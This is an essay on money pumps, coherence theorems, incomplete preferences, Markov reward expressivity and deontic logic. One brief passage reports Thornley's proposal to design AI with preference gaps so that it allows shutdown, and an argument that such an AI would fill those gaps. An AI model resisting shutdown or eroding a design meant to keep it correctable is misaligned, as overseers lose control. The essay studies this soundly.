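If she refuses all four, she keeps the good table for free. We assume that neither $2 nor the rain is enough to close her gap.

Gustafsson's argument relies on a rule of caution: take an option if refusing it might lead to something worse and could not lead to anything better. Ruth might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her helping in the rain, and could not lead to anything she prefers to helping in the dry, so under this rule she accepts it. The second offer is then a choice between dinner minus $2 and helping in the dry, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $2 instead of $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to dinner minus $1, so she accepts it and pays the dollar.

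Thornley replies that Ruth can follow a policy of never taking an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. If she has turned down the good table, she won't accept the noisy one. In the scheme with four offers, she won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and she won't help in the rain after refusing to help in the dry. Under this policy, refusing the first offer can lead only to a free dinner or to helping in the dry. She prefers the free dinner to dinner minus $1, and helping in the dry is no worse than that, so she should now refuse under the same rule of caution.

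This policy never makes Ruth act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she reasons backwards. Suppose she turned down the good table and now has two options left, one of which the policy rules out because it is worse than the good table. The policy would make her act against her preferences only if the other option were even worse. But then both options would be worse than the good table, and she would have foreseen this and kept the good table.

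Gustafsson would say that the good table is now a sunk cost. He assumes that rational choice depends only on what can still happen, so if Ruth has no preference between helping her neighbour and the noisy table, he sees nothing irrational about taking either. He considers a similar policy, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers not to, and grants that his argument against gaps would fail if rationality required that policy. But an agent can have a policy that rationality doesn't require. Gustafsson wants to show that gaps are irrational, while Thornley wants to know whether a capable agent with gaps has to suffer losses. Thornley only needs the policy to be available and to leave the agent no worse off by its own standards.

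The arguments may also depend on how we interpret a gap in someone's preferences. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson discusses someone who cannot rank a career as a clarinettist against a career in law. This person may have no preference between the careers, or it may be indeterminate which preference they have.

### Is there a theorem?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage concern which preferences fit a utility function, not losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but only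 if their degrees of belief break the rules of probability. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Yudkowsky, who had made the best-known popular case for coherence theorems, responded that money pumps could justify the missing assumptions of transitivity and completeness. He argued that the usual pump would establish transitivity. For completeness, he argued that a trader could switch the agent between any two options it did not rank, in whichever direction made money, because the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that the usual pump rules out only cyclic preferences, not every violation of transitivity, and that the refusal policy gives the agent a reason to object.

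Yudkowsky objected that a rock never pursues a dominated strategy either, because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of a capable agent that behaved incoherently without losing anything as a result. One reader suggested an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it contains more of one fruit and at least as many of the other, where the fruits are apples and bananas. This agent has no preference between two apples and two bananas, or between three apples and two bananas. No utility function represents its preferences exactly, but with the refusal policy it never gives up fruit for nothing.

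Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a coherence theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* includes results that translate consistent preferences into a mathematical structure, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem qualifies. Thornley's narrower claim about dominated strategies is right for the theorems he lists.

Yudkowsky also gives an argument that doesn't involve cycles. He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and cares only about how many lives it saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, and a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could buy the machine instead, save two more lives and spend $900,000 less. If no such improvement is possible, he will choose as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he would never think in those terms. The price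 may fit his choices only roughly, because a large project may exceed what remains of his budget.

The same reasoning applies to someone who values several things. Suppose Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges for four apples each and sold them for two or three. According to Yudkowsky, whenever no consistent set of relative values fits someone's trades, they could have rearranged those trades to end up with more of at least one thing and no less of anything else.

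This is a good reason to trade at consistent rates, but it does not require Alice to have complete preferences beforehand. When the trading starts, Ruth could pick either of the two utility functions that represented her gap and stick to it. Someone watching her would then find a utility function that fits everything she does. A reader of Thornley's post proposed describing agents with gaps this way, as if they rolled a die to choose a utility function, and Thornley thought that sounded right.

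### Do agents have reason to fill their gaps?

An agent that avoids losses might still miss out on gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences can do better by filling them. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that nothing was inherently wrong with such gaps, but he has since changed his mind.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

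| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Strangers offer John and David random pizza swaps, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Yet both would be better off if they swapped mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

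They could therefore sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the swap to anchovy and David gives up his veto on the swap to pepperoni. One of these swaps might come up much more often than the other, so they make each promise binding only with a certain probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract then just replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. If it shifts ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility.

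This is the money pump against Ruth's gap in reverse. Swapping the good table for helping the neighbour, and then helping the neighbour for the noisy table, makes her worse off, while making the same swaps in the opposite direction makes her better off. If she only accepts swaps to options she positively prefers, she avoids the loss but also misses the gain.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. One is that John and David ignore the future when considering a swap but think ahead when signing the contract. If they also thought ahead while trading, a mushroom pizza might be valuable just because someone was likely to offer sausage for it, and its value would change as time ran out. If they disagreed about which offers were likely, they might not find probabilities that suited them both.

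Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps in its preferences. Thornley's policy needs care when chance is involved. Suppose Ruth turns down $5 in favour of a coin toss for $20, loses, and is then offered $1 as a consolation. Taken literally, the policy requires her to refuse the dollar because it is worse than the $5 she turned down. Petersen's rule applies to whole plans instead. At each point, the agent sets aside any available plan that is worse than another. From the rest, it picks one that was also not worse than another of these plans at any earlier point.

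This works even if the agent's preferences aren't transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which at least one step is a strict preference and the rest are strict preferences or ties. Preferences can be extended to a full ranking exactly when they meet this condition. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, an agent with such preferences who follows the rule never ends up with a dominated plan, whether it picks the best plan available at each step or reasons backwards from what it would do later. With backward reasoning, the result also covers uncertain outcomes, even when their probabilities depend on what the agent plans to do.

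The pizza argument seems consistent with this. John and David did badly because they refused every swap that one of them disliked. An agent that compares whole plans could notice that always refusing is worse than some other plan, and choose that plan instead without filling the gaps in its preferences.

Petersen also considers whether the rule would gradually turn an agent with gaps in its preferences into one without them. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. A critic objected that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent commits to a plan. If options appear that the agent had not thought of, it may come to look as if it has fewer gaps, but Petersen proves that some sets of options always remain unranked in cases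 without chance events.

Thornley has proposed designing AI systems with gaps in their preferences so that they will let people shut them down. If Wentworth and Lorell's argument is correct, such a design would be unstable, because the system would have a reason to fill the gaps.

### Independence and sticking to a plan

The people who made the Allais choices had no cycles or gaps, but they violated independence by preferring lottery A to lottery B and lottery D to lottery C. Suppose you share these preferences, and would also take $1 million for certain over ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million. You hold lottery D, which pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing otherwise. Following Gustafsson's scheme, a trader makes two offers:

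1. Pay a small fee now and keep D.
2. If you refused, the trader checks your ticket. If its number is 11 or lower, you may swap D for a certain $1 million.

You would accept the swap. Refusing to pay the fee is therefore equivalent to holding lottery C, which pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. You prefer D to C, even after the fee, so you pay it. But you could have refused both offers and kept D for free. (If you would rather have the ten chances in eleven than the certain million, a similar scheme works if you start with lottery A.)

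One response is to decide at the start to refuse both offers, and then stick to that decision. Edward McClennen introduced this approach, called resolute choice, in 1990. It also defeats the dean's scheme against cycles. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all. If you refuse the million while still preferring it, you are acting against your own preferences, which are supposed to include everything you care about. If you change your preferences so that you no longer want the million, you avoid the loss by giving up the preferences that caused it, which was the point of the money-pump argument. If you bind yourself so that you can't accept, you are using an option that wasn't in the original problem, and the trader could charge you for it. Gustafsson thinks that if you care about keeping to your plan for its own sake, you are giving weight to something that no longer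 matters.

These replies depend on his assumption that the past and the paths not taken are irrelevant to a rational choice. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects that assumption, holding that some problems reward agents who choose a policy for all the situations they might have been in, rather than choosing afresh in each one.

Fairness is one example of why someone might agree. Suppose Ruth can help only one of two neighbours. She considers them equally deserving, and prefers tossing a coin to picking one herself. This violates independence, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either. If the past were irrelevant, she would want to toss the coin again as soon as it had landed, and a trader could charge her a penny for every new toss. But most people in her position would accept the result, because both neighbours have had their chance. We can also treat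 "helping a neighbour after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "helping a neighbour", and then her preference may not violate independence.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* also credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with an example of a rational preference that violates independence and avoids exploitation. In conversation with the author, Garrabrant called a utility function a fairly innocent idea as long as nobody assumes that it is linear in probabilities. The Allais choosers can have a utility function that is not linear in probabilities.

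Gustafsson has no full money pump for continuity. The strict Ruth would give up a guaranteed dinner for any chance of saving the patient. A trader could charge her a fixed price for a chance of one in a billion or one in a trillion, and would almost never have to deliver anything. But she could not have had that chance for free, and saving the patient matters infinitely more to her than the price.

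### Will agents become more consistent?

A money pump may show that an agent's preferences are defective without giving any reason to expect them to change. Writers on AI have often wanted to predict that they will change as well. In an example from Steve Omohundro, a person prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis. This example is more realistic than the one with the dean because nobody is exploiting the traveller. In 2007 Omohundro tried to derive expected utility maximisation from the absence of vulnerabilities like this one, but Thornley objects that he ignored the possibility of gaps in an agent's preferences.

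Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more cautious prediction. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which she mainly wrote, sets out when that prediction would apply. The risk of losses can change an agent from within only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to be worth its attention, and the agent can alter its own preferences and regards the losses as a reason to do so.

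That last condition is less obvious than it sounds. Someone who has paid to trade around a cycle has lost money, but each swap seemed worth the price to them. They could conclude that their preferences need fixing, or that the loss was acceptable.

Grace therefore expects some pressure towards consistency, but adds that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Where it has an effect, she expects agents to become less conflicted versions of themselves. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen might settle on twelve, but is unlikely to develop an entirely new desire. She also expects such agents to pursue their goals more effectively, as a company does when it stops rotating between three chief executives who undo each other's work.

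An agent's designers could also remove its inconsistencies, if they notice them and care. Yudkowsky suggests that a very capable AI could still make circular choices in ways too complicated for people to detect, in which case we might as well treat it as having a consistent ranking.

Pressure to avoid losses also does not always push an agent towards having a utility function. Omohundro's traveller could give up one of the three preferences, but could also make a rule never to take a taxi back to a city they have already left. If an agent has gaps in its preferences rather than cycles, a policy like Thornley's or Petersen's prevents dominated choices without changing those preferences. Which solution leaves the agent better off depends on the offers it meets, how far ahead it can see them, and what it would have to give up by refusing.

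## How outcomes are described, and whether any behaviour can be called consistent

The example of Erna, the dinner guest who left the last apple but took it when there was also an orange, is adapted from one by the economist Amartya Sen, who used a second apple instead of an orange. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

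A ranking fits the guest's choices once we describe the outcomes more fully. Taking an apple and leaving another is a different outcome from taking the last apple. If she likes the first best, then taking nothing, then taking the last apple, we can assign utilities of 2, 1 and 0. She then gets the most utility by taking an apple when there are two (2 instead of 1) and taking nothing when there is one (1 instead of 0).

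Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss a similar rule, also from Sen: don't take the biggest slice of cake. Taking the medium slice is fine if there is a bigger one and greedy if there isn't. Whether a slice is the biggest depends on the other slices, so no ranking of the slices themselves can capture the rule.

In another of Sen's examples, you would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but you would stay at home if he offered you a choice of tea or cocaine. Here the extra option gives you information. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain that you may prefer tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with it. When he mentions only tea, you don't know which kind of house it is and you take the chance, but when he also mentions cocaine, you know that his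 house has it and you stay at home.

Bossert and Suzumura also handle the apple without splitting outcomes. They list the choices that a norm forbids, each as a pair of an option and a menu, and require a ranking to fit only the person's choices among the remaining options. The guest then prefers an apple to nothing whether or not it is the last one, but the norm forbids taking the last one. So the same behaviour fits both a guest who doesn't want the last apple and a guest who wants it but follows a rule.

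### Splitting the outcomes in a cycle

Redescription can also remove a cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He explains that if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, he would look like a coward, whereas nobody would think that of him for turning down Rome. "Home" therefore covers two outcomes, and his order from best to worst is:

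1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

The trick works whether or not there is a good reason for the distinction. To remove the cycle Ruth had when she was ill, we can write the rejected option into every outcome:

| Choice | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner or Neighbour | Dinner, having turned down Neighbour | Neighbour, having turned down Dinner |
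| Neighbour or Home | Neighbour, having turned down Home | Home, having turned down Neighbour |
| Home or Dinner | Home, having turned down Dinner | Dinner, having turned down Home |

Ruth's three options have become six outcomes. Each outcome appears in only one row, so no set of choices could form a cycle. She could make the three choices in eight ways. Six of these rank the original options and two form cycles, but after the split all eight can be represented by a utility function.

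The numbers are also of little use to her. If all three options are open on the same evening, she has to compare outcomes such as "Dinner, having turned down both Neighbour and Home", and the table contains none of these.

Dietrich and List make this point about moral theories. If we build the whole context into each option, so that no option can occur twice, a ranking can represent any set of verdicts, but it only restates them. We also can no longer ask whether an act that is permissible in one situation is also permissible in another. They suggest restricting which properties may count, for example by excluding the property of being this particular option in this particular context.

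### A utility function for any behaviour

We can extend the trick to everything an agent does. A history is a full record of what has happened, and a policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. We can assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the agent always acts as its policy specifies, and 0 to all others. An agent that follows its policy then gets 1 for certain, even if chance affects what happens around it, and no other policy can do better. So every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function. Even someone who has paid the dean $60 to go round a cycle of academic jobs counts as a maximiser, because we can assign 1 to the history in which they pay.

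Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, scores each step separately, with

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Shah was responding to the idea that a highly intelligent AI must be goal-directed because it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Grace uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's counterexamples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximise some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit either, but neither seems to have a goal.

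Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent on purpose, but that is a fact about the people who build agents and doesn't follow from the theorems. An argument that an AI will pursue outcomes therefore needs a further premise, such as that its developers trained it on a score that depends only on results. Shah does expect an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

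The construction shows that any behaviour fits some utility function, but the same is not true of all preferences. If we could ask an agent to compare lotteries over complete histories, including histories it would never bring about, its answers could still be cyclic or violate independence.

The construction also can't help us predict anything, because we would need to know what the agent does at every possible decision point before we could write down the utility function. A series of ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,023 such points, counting each possible record of earlier answers separately. Ruth's original four numbers were more useful because they determined all six comparisons between pairs of outcomes and every comparison between lotteries over the four outcomes.

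### Which differences may count?

Transitivity can rule out preferences only if there is a limit on which outcomes we may treat as different. Broome calls the lack of such a limit the "emptiness problem". He proposes that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are presumably a reason to prefer taking an apple when others remain to taking the last one. If looking like a coward is not a good enough reason for Maurice to distinguish two ways of staying at home, they are the same outcome and his preferences are cyclic.

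Broome also suggests an alternative that lets us split outcomes freely but requires people to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless a difference between them justifies a preference. Maurice would then have to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, although he ranks one first and the other last.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson modifies Broome's first proposal so that two outcomes are the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. Suppose that losing the pyramids and losing the giant panda are so different that it would be irrational either to prefer one or to be indifferent. Broome's test would then absurdly treat them as a single outcome, while Gustafsson's keeps them apart.

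All these proposals depend on a view about which preferences are rational, which is a substantial assumption to add to a requirement that looked purely formal. David Hume held that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason. Moderate Humeans accept any single preference as long as it is consistent with the person's others, so they can't say it is irrational for Maurice to care how he came to stay at home. Broome concluded that they must either accept every pattern of choices or stop being Humeans.

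Jamie Dreier tried to rescue them by asking what Maurice himself cares about, and in particular whether he would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. Maurice could never face this choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering rather than Rome. But if he has the preference, Dreier thinks the distinction is genuine and Maurice's choices are rational. If Maurice simply hasn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, they are irrational.

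Mamou objects that this question doesn't work for everyone. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome, so a question about two ways of staying at home would miss the distinction. To be sure of finding it, we would have to ask her about every outcome paired with every alternative.

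Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. We would need a separate theory of how people represent their choices. This keeps substantive values out of the axioms, but it also means we can't show that Ruth is inconsistent just by watching her. We would have to know how she saw her options, which is close to what Sen had argued.

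### Rules that need a memory

People who design a goal for a machine can decide in advance what its utility function may depend on. Which rules the function can express is then a mathematical question.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The standard kind is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. If the agent visits the two states one after the other, this becomes the rule "do not do the same thing twice".

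Suppose Ruth cooks on Monday and Tuesday, can make soup or pasta, and doesn't want the same meal twice. Write M for Monday's rewards and T for Tuesday's:

| Monday | Tuesday | Follows the rule? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Pasta | Yes | M(soup) + T(pasta) |
| Pasta | Soup | Yes | M(pasta) + T(soup) |
| Soup | Soup | No | M(soup) + T(soup) |
| Pasta | Pasta | No | M(pasta) + T(pasta) |

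The first two totals add up to the same amount as the last two, because each sum contains all four rewards once. The two plans that follow the rule therefore can't both score higher than the two that break it. Counting Tuesday's rewards for less than Monday's doesn't change this, because both sums include the same Tuesday rewards. A utility function over histories can represent the rule by giving 1 to the first two rows and 0 to the others.

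A Markov reward could still get Ruth to follow the rule. If she earns a point for soup on Monday and a point for pasta on Tuesday, she will cook soup and then pasta. But pasta followed by soup scores 0, less than either plan that breaks the rule. If she made pasta on Monday by mistake, the reward would lead her to make pasta again on Tuesday.

Abel and colleagues normally require all acceptable policies to be equally good and better than every unacceptable one. Some rules, such as "anything except pasta on both nights", fail this test but pass a looser one that lets the acceptable policies differ in value. Giving one point for each night of soup scores the three acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0, but no Markov reward can make the three equal without raising the fourth to the same level. The rule "do not do the same thing twice" fails even the looser test.

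Such failures are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, usually for environments with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But for some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments but no single reward works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

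*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond individual counterexamples and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three kinds of task. These are tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent is sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An instruction to always keep a way back open is modal. Maurice's concern about looking like a coward is also modal in a sense, because it depends on a trip he could have taken.

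All these limits depend on what we include in a state. If Tuesday's state records what Ruth cooked on Monday, a Markov reward can give her a point for cooking something else. If the state records everything that has happened, a Markov reward can make any policy optimal, by Shah's construction. But Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could feasibly learn from rewards that depend on whole histories, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

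Some rules need much less memory than others. If Ruth knows 30 dishes and doesn't want to cook the same one two days in a row, she only has to remember yesterday's dinner. If she never wants to repeat a dish, she has to remember which of the 30 she has already cooked, and there are more than a billion possible sets of those.

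## Whether rules with exceptions can be turned into a ranking

A set of rules can have a ranking even if every rule in it has exceptions. Only certain combinations of rules make a ranking impossible, and a mechanical test can find them.

Ruth says that she keeps her promises, but she breaks them to save lives. On one interpretation, she has stated only part of her rule. Her full rule also includes whatever she uses to decide when to break a promise, so it has no exceptions. When she leaves her friend waiting at the restaurant so she can give blood, she is following the full rule.

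She could probably never write down the full rule. She would also miss the dinner if her kitchen were on fire, and there must be many other exceptions she has never considered. She might even refuse to be bound by any list, however carefully someone had compiled it from her past decisions. But a ranking requires only that her judgments be consistent with one another. Consistency is easier to see in rules we can write down, so we start with those.

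### What a rule requires of a ranking

In the late 1960s, the logicians Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson began to interpret conditional obligations by ranking possible situations, where a situation includes both the circumstances and what you do in them. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) surveys the systems that grew out of this work. Their basic idea is that "if C, you ought to do A" is true when you do A in all the best situations where C holds.

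For example, suppose Ruth ranks four situations from best to worst:

1. There is no emergency, and she keeps her promise.
2. There is an emergency, and she breaks her promise to deal with it.
3. There is no emergency, and she breaks her promise.
4. There is an emergency, and she keeps her promise.

"You ought to keep your promise" is true because she keeps it in the best situation of all. "In an emergency, you ought to break your promise" is also true, because the second situation, where she breaks it in an emergency, is better than the fourth, where she keeps it in one. The rules are consistent because the first is about the best of all the situations and the second is about the best of the emergencies. In the same way, the tallest pupil in a school can be a girl while the tallest pupil in its chess club is a boy.

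This reading blocks two inferences. "You ought to keep your promise" no longer implies "you ought to keep your promise in an emergency". And if there is an emergency, "in an emergency, you ought to break your promise" does not imply the unconditional "you ought to break your promise". Parent describes the failure of these two inferences as the main formal feature we expect of rules with exceptions.

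But if adding a condition could always cancel a rule, Ruth's rule would be nearly useless. Nothing in the definition requires her to keep a promise on a Tuesday, because the best Tuesdays might be ones on which she breaks it. We need a further assumption, for example that every situation is as good as the rules allow. Tuesdays are then as good as other days, so she should keep her promises on them too. *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* (Boutilier) takes this assumption from research on statements like "birds fly", and shows that such statements have the same logical structure as conditional obligations.

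### A test for sets of rules

"Birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" are compatible, although penguins are birds. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, give a procedure for deciding whether any ranking satisfies a whole set of such statements. It rests on a theorem by the philosopher Ernest Adams, and it works equally well for obligations. Here is a set in which the last rule is an exception to an exception:

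1. Keep your promises.
2. In an emergency, break them.
3. In an emergency where help has arrived, keep them.

When a rule applies, a situation obeys it if Ruth does what it requires and violates it if she does something else. A set of rules *tolerates* one of its members if some situation obeys that rule and violates none of the others. To test whether some ranking satisfies the whole set, we remove every rule that the set tolerates, then repeat this with the rules that are left. Such a ranking exists if we can eventually remove every rule, but not if we reach a remaining set that tolerates none of its members.

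- In the first round, we can remove rule 1, because keeping a promise when there is no emergency violates nothing. Rule 2 stays, because breaking a promise in an emergency violates rule 1. Rule 3 stays too, because keeping a promise once help has arrived violates rule 2.
- In the second round, rule 1 is gone, so breaking a promise in an emergency before help arrives violates nothing. We remove rule 2, but rule 3 still conflicts with it.
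- In the third round, only rule 3 is left, and Ruth can obey it.

The order in which we removed the rules also gives us a utility function. A situation that violates no rules scores 3. Otherwise, its score depends on which of its violated rules we removed last: 2 for rule 1, 1 for rule 2 and 0 for rule 3.

| Situation | Rules violated | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency, promise kept | None | 3 |
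| No emergency, promise broken | 1 | 2 |
| Emergency without help, promise broken | 1 | 2 |
| Emergency without help, promise kept | 2 | 1 |
| Emergency with help, promise kept | 2 | 1 |
| Emergency with help, promise broken | 1 and 3 | 0 |

In each of the three circumstances, what Ruth ought to do has the higher number.

To see why the test works, suppose some ranking satisfies all the rules. At any stage, pick a best situation among those where at least one remaining rule applies. It can't violate any remaining rule, because some situation that obeyed that rule would then be better. So it obeys every remaining rule that applies to it, which means we can always remove at least one more rule. Conversely, suppose we can remove every rule. For each rule, we found a situation that obeyed it and violated only rules removed in earlier rounds. That situation scores higher than any situation that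 violates the rule, so the scores satisfy every rule.

The test also takes fairly little computation. A set of 100 rules needs at most 5,050 tolerance checks, and each check is quick if the rules have a simple "if these things hold, do that" form.

*Deciding Consistency of Databases Containing Defeasible and Strict Information* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 2013) extends the test to sets that include strict rules, which allow no exceptions. The strict rules stay in place until all the others have been removed. If Ruth's first rule were strict, we could never remove the second, because breaking a promise in an emergency would always violate the first. Similarly, "all birds fly" is incompatible with "typically, penguins are birds" and "typically, penguins don't fly". The set passes if we replace "all birds fly" with "typically, birds fly", but fails again if we add "typically, birds are penguins",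 because penguins can't be both the exception and the normal case.

Like the axioms of expected utility, the test does not restrict what the rules require, so we can use logic to show that a ranking exists but not that it is the right one. If we swapped "keep" and "break" in all three of Ruth's rules, we could still remove them in the same order.

### Rules that form a cycle

We can write the cyclic preferences that Ruth had when she was ill as rules about which option to avoid:

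| Rule | How to obey it | Rule this violates |
|---|---|---|
| Of Dinner or Neighbour, avoid Neighbour | Choose Dinner | Of Home or Dinner, avoid Dinner |
| Of Neighbour or Home, avoid Home | Choose Neighbour | Of Dinner or Neighbour, avoid Neighbour |
| Of Home or Dinner, avoid Dinner | Choose Home | Of Neighbour or Home, avoid Home |

The set tolerates none of its rules, so the test stops in the first round. If Ruth gives up any one of the three, the other two pass the test. Without the last rule, for example, we can remove the first rule and then the second, which gives her the ranking Dinner, Neighbour, Home.

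These rules cannot be turned into a ranking, even though none of them contains an exception. The rules about emergencies contain two exceptions but can be turned into a ranking, because each rule settles a choice in different circumstances. Here, each option appears in two comparisons. Exceptions prevent a ranking only if they produce a cycle of comparisons, as "take the higher rank unless the difference in pay is large" did for the three academic jobs.

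We could also keep all three rules and let the comparisons between situations form a cycle. Each rule then holds when Ruth has only two options. But when she has all three, none is at least as good as both of the others. If a best situation must be at least as good as every alternative, then no situation is best. Anything is true of every member of an empty group, so Ruth ought to choose Dinner and also ought not to. Parent describes a proposal by Sven Ove Hansson that avoids this by counting one situation as at least as good as another if a chain of comparisons leads from the first to the second. All three options then tie for best, but none of Ruth's three rules is true any more.

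### When the exception looks like a fault

Under the utilities for the emergency rules, Ruth can get 2 by breaking her promise in an emergency without help, but at most 1 once help has arrived. Oddly, an agent with these utilities would therefore send the ambulance away if it could.

This problem follows from Hansson's definition, so a different way of scoring would not solve it. Under rule 2, Ruth breaks her promise in all the best emergency situations. If help had arrived in one of them, that situation would also be among the best situations with help, and under rule 3 she keeps her promise in all of those. She cannot do both, so help has arrived in none of the best emergency situations. By the definition, this means that help ought not to arrive in an emergency.

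The philosopher John Horty raised this objection with an example from etiquette. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. Hansson's reading then implies that you ought not to be served asparagus. Parent (2026) calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception" in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*.

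One remedy is to stop counting a rule as violated when you are obeying a more specific rule that overrides it. Eating asparagus with your fingers is then as good as eating something else with a fork, and Ruth has no reason to send the ambulance away. But people now eat with their fingers in some of the best situations, so it is no longer true in general that you ought not to eat with your fingers. Parent therefore uses two orderings, one for how good a situation is and one for how normal it is, to keep the general rule without treating eating asparagus by hand as a fault.

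None of this changes what Ruth should do once she knows her circumstances. The rules rank her options within each set of circumstances, and the difficulty is in comparing one set with another. This difficulty matters only if she can influence her circumstances or has to act before she knows them.

The definition has another problem when you don't know what will happen. On a cloudy day, the best situation may be one where it stays dry and you have left your umbrella at home, so by this definition it isn't true that you ought to take it. Pearl (2013), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, interprets advice about avoiding danger differently. "You ought to do A if C" means that once you know C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it.

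Pearl scores each situation by how surprising it is and how good or bad it is, with each step on either scale standing for a very large factor. Being caught in the rain without an umbrella is one step bad. You ought to take an umbrella when it is cloudy, because rain would be no surprise. When the sky is clear, rain would be one step surprising, which cancels the one step of badness, so you no longer have to take it. The exception for clear days follows from the scores, so nobody has to write it into the rule.

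### After a rule has been broken

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle about what to do after breaking a rule. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't go.

All of this sounds consistent, but in simple logics of obligation it leads to conflicting conclusions. Since the man ought to go, and ought to tell them if he goes, it seems that he ought to tell them. But since he isn't going, it also seems that he ought not to. A logic that only divides situations into good and bad can't compare the bad ones. A ranking can put going and telling at the top and telling without going at the bottom, which makes all three rules true. To find out what the man should do now, Boutilier looks at the best situations that fit the facts. Since he isn't going, the best he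 can do is not to tell them that he is.

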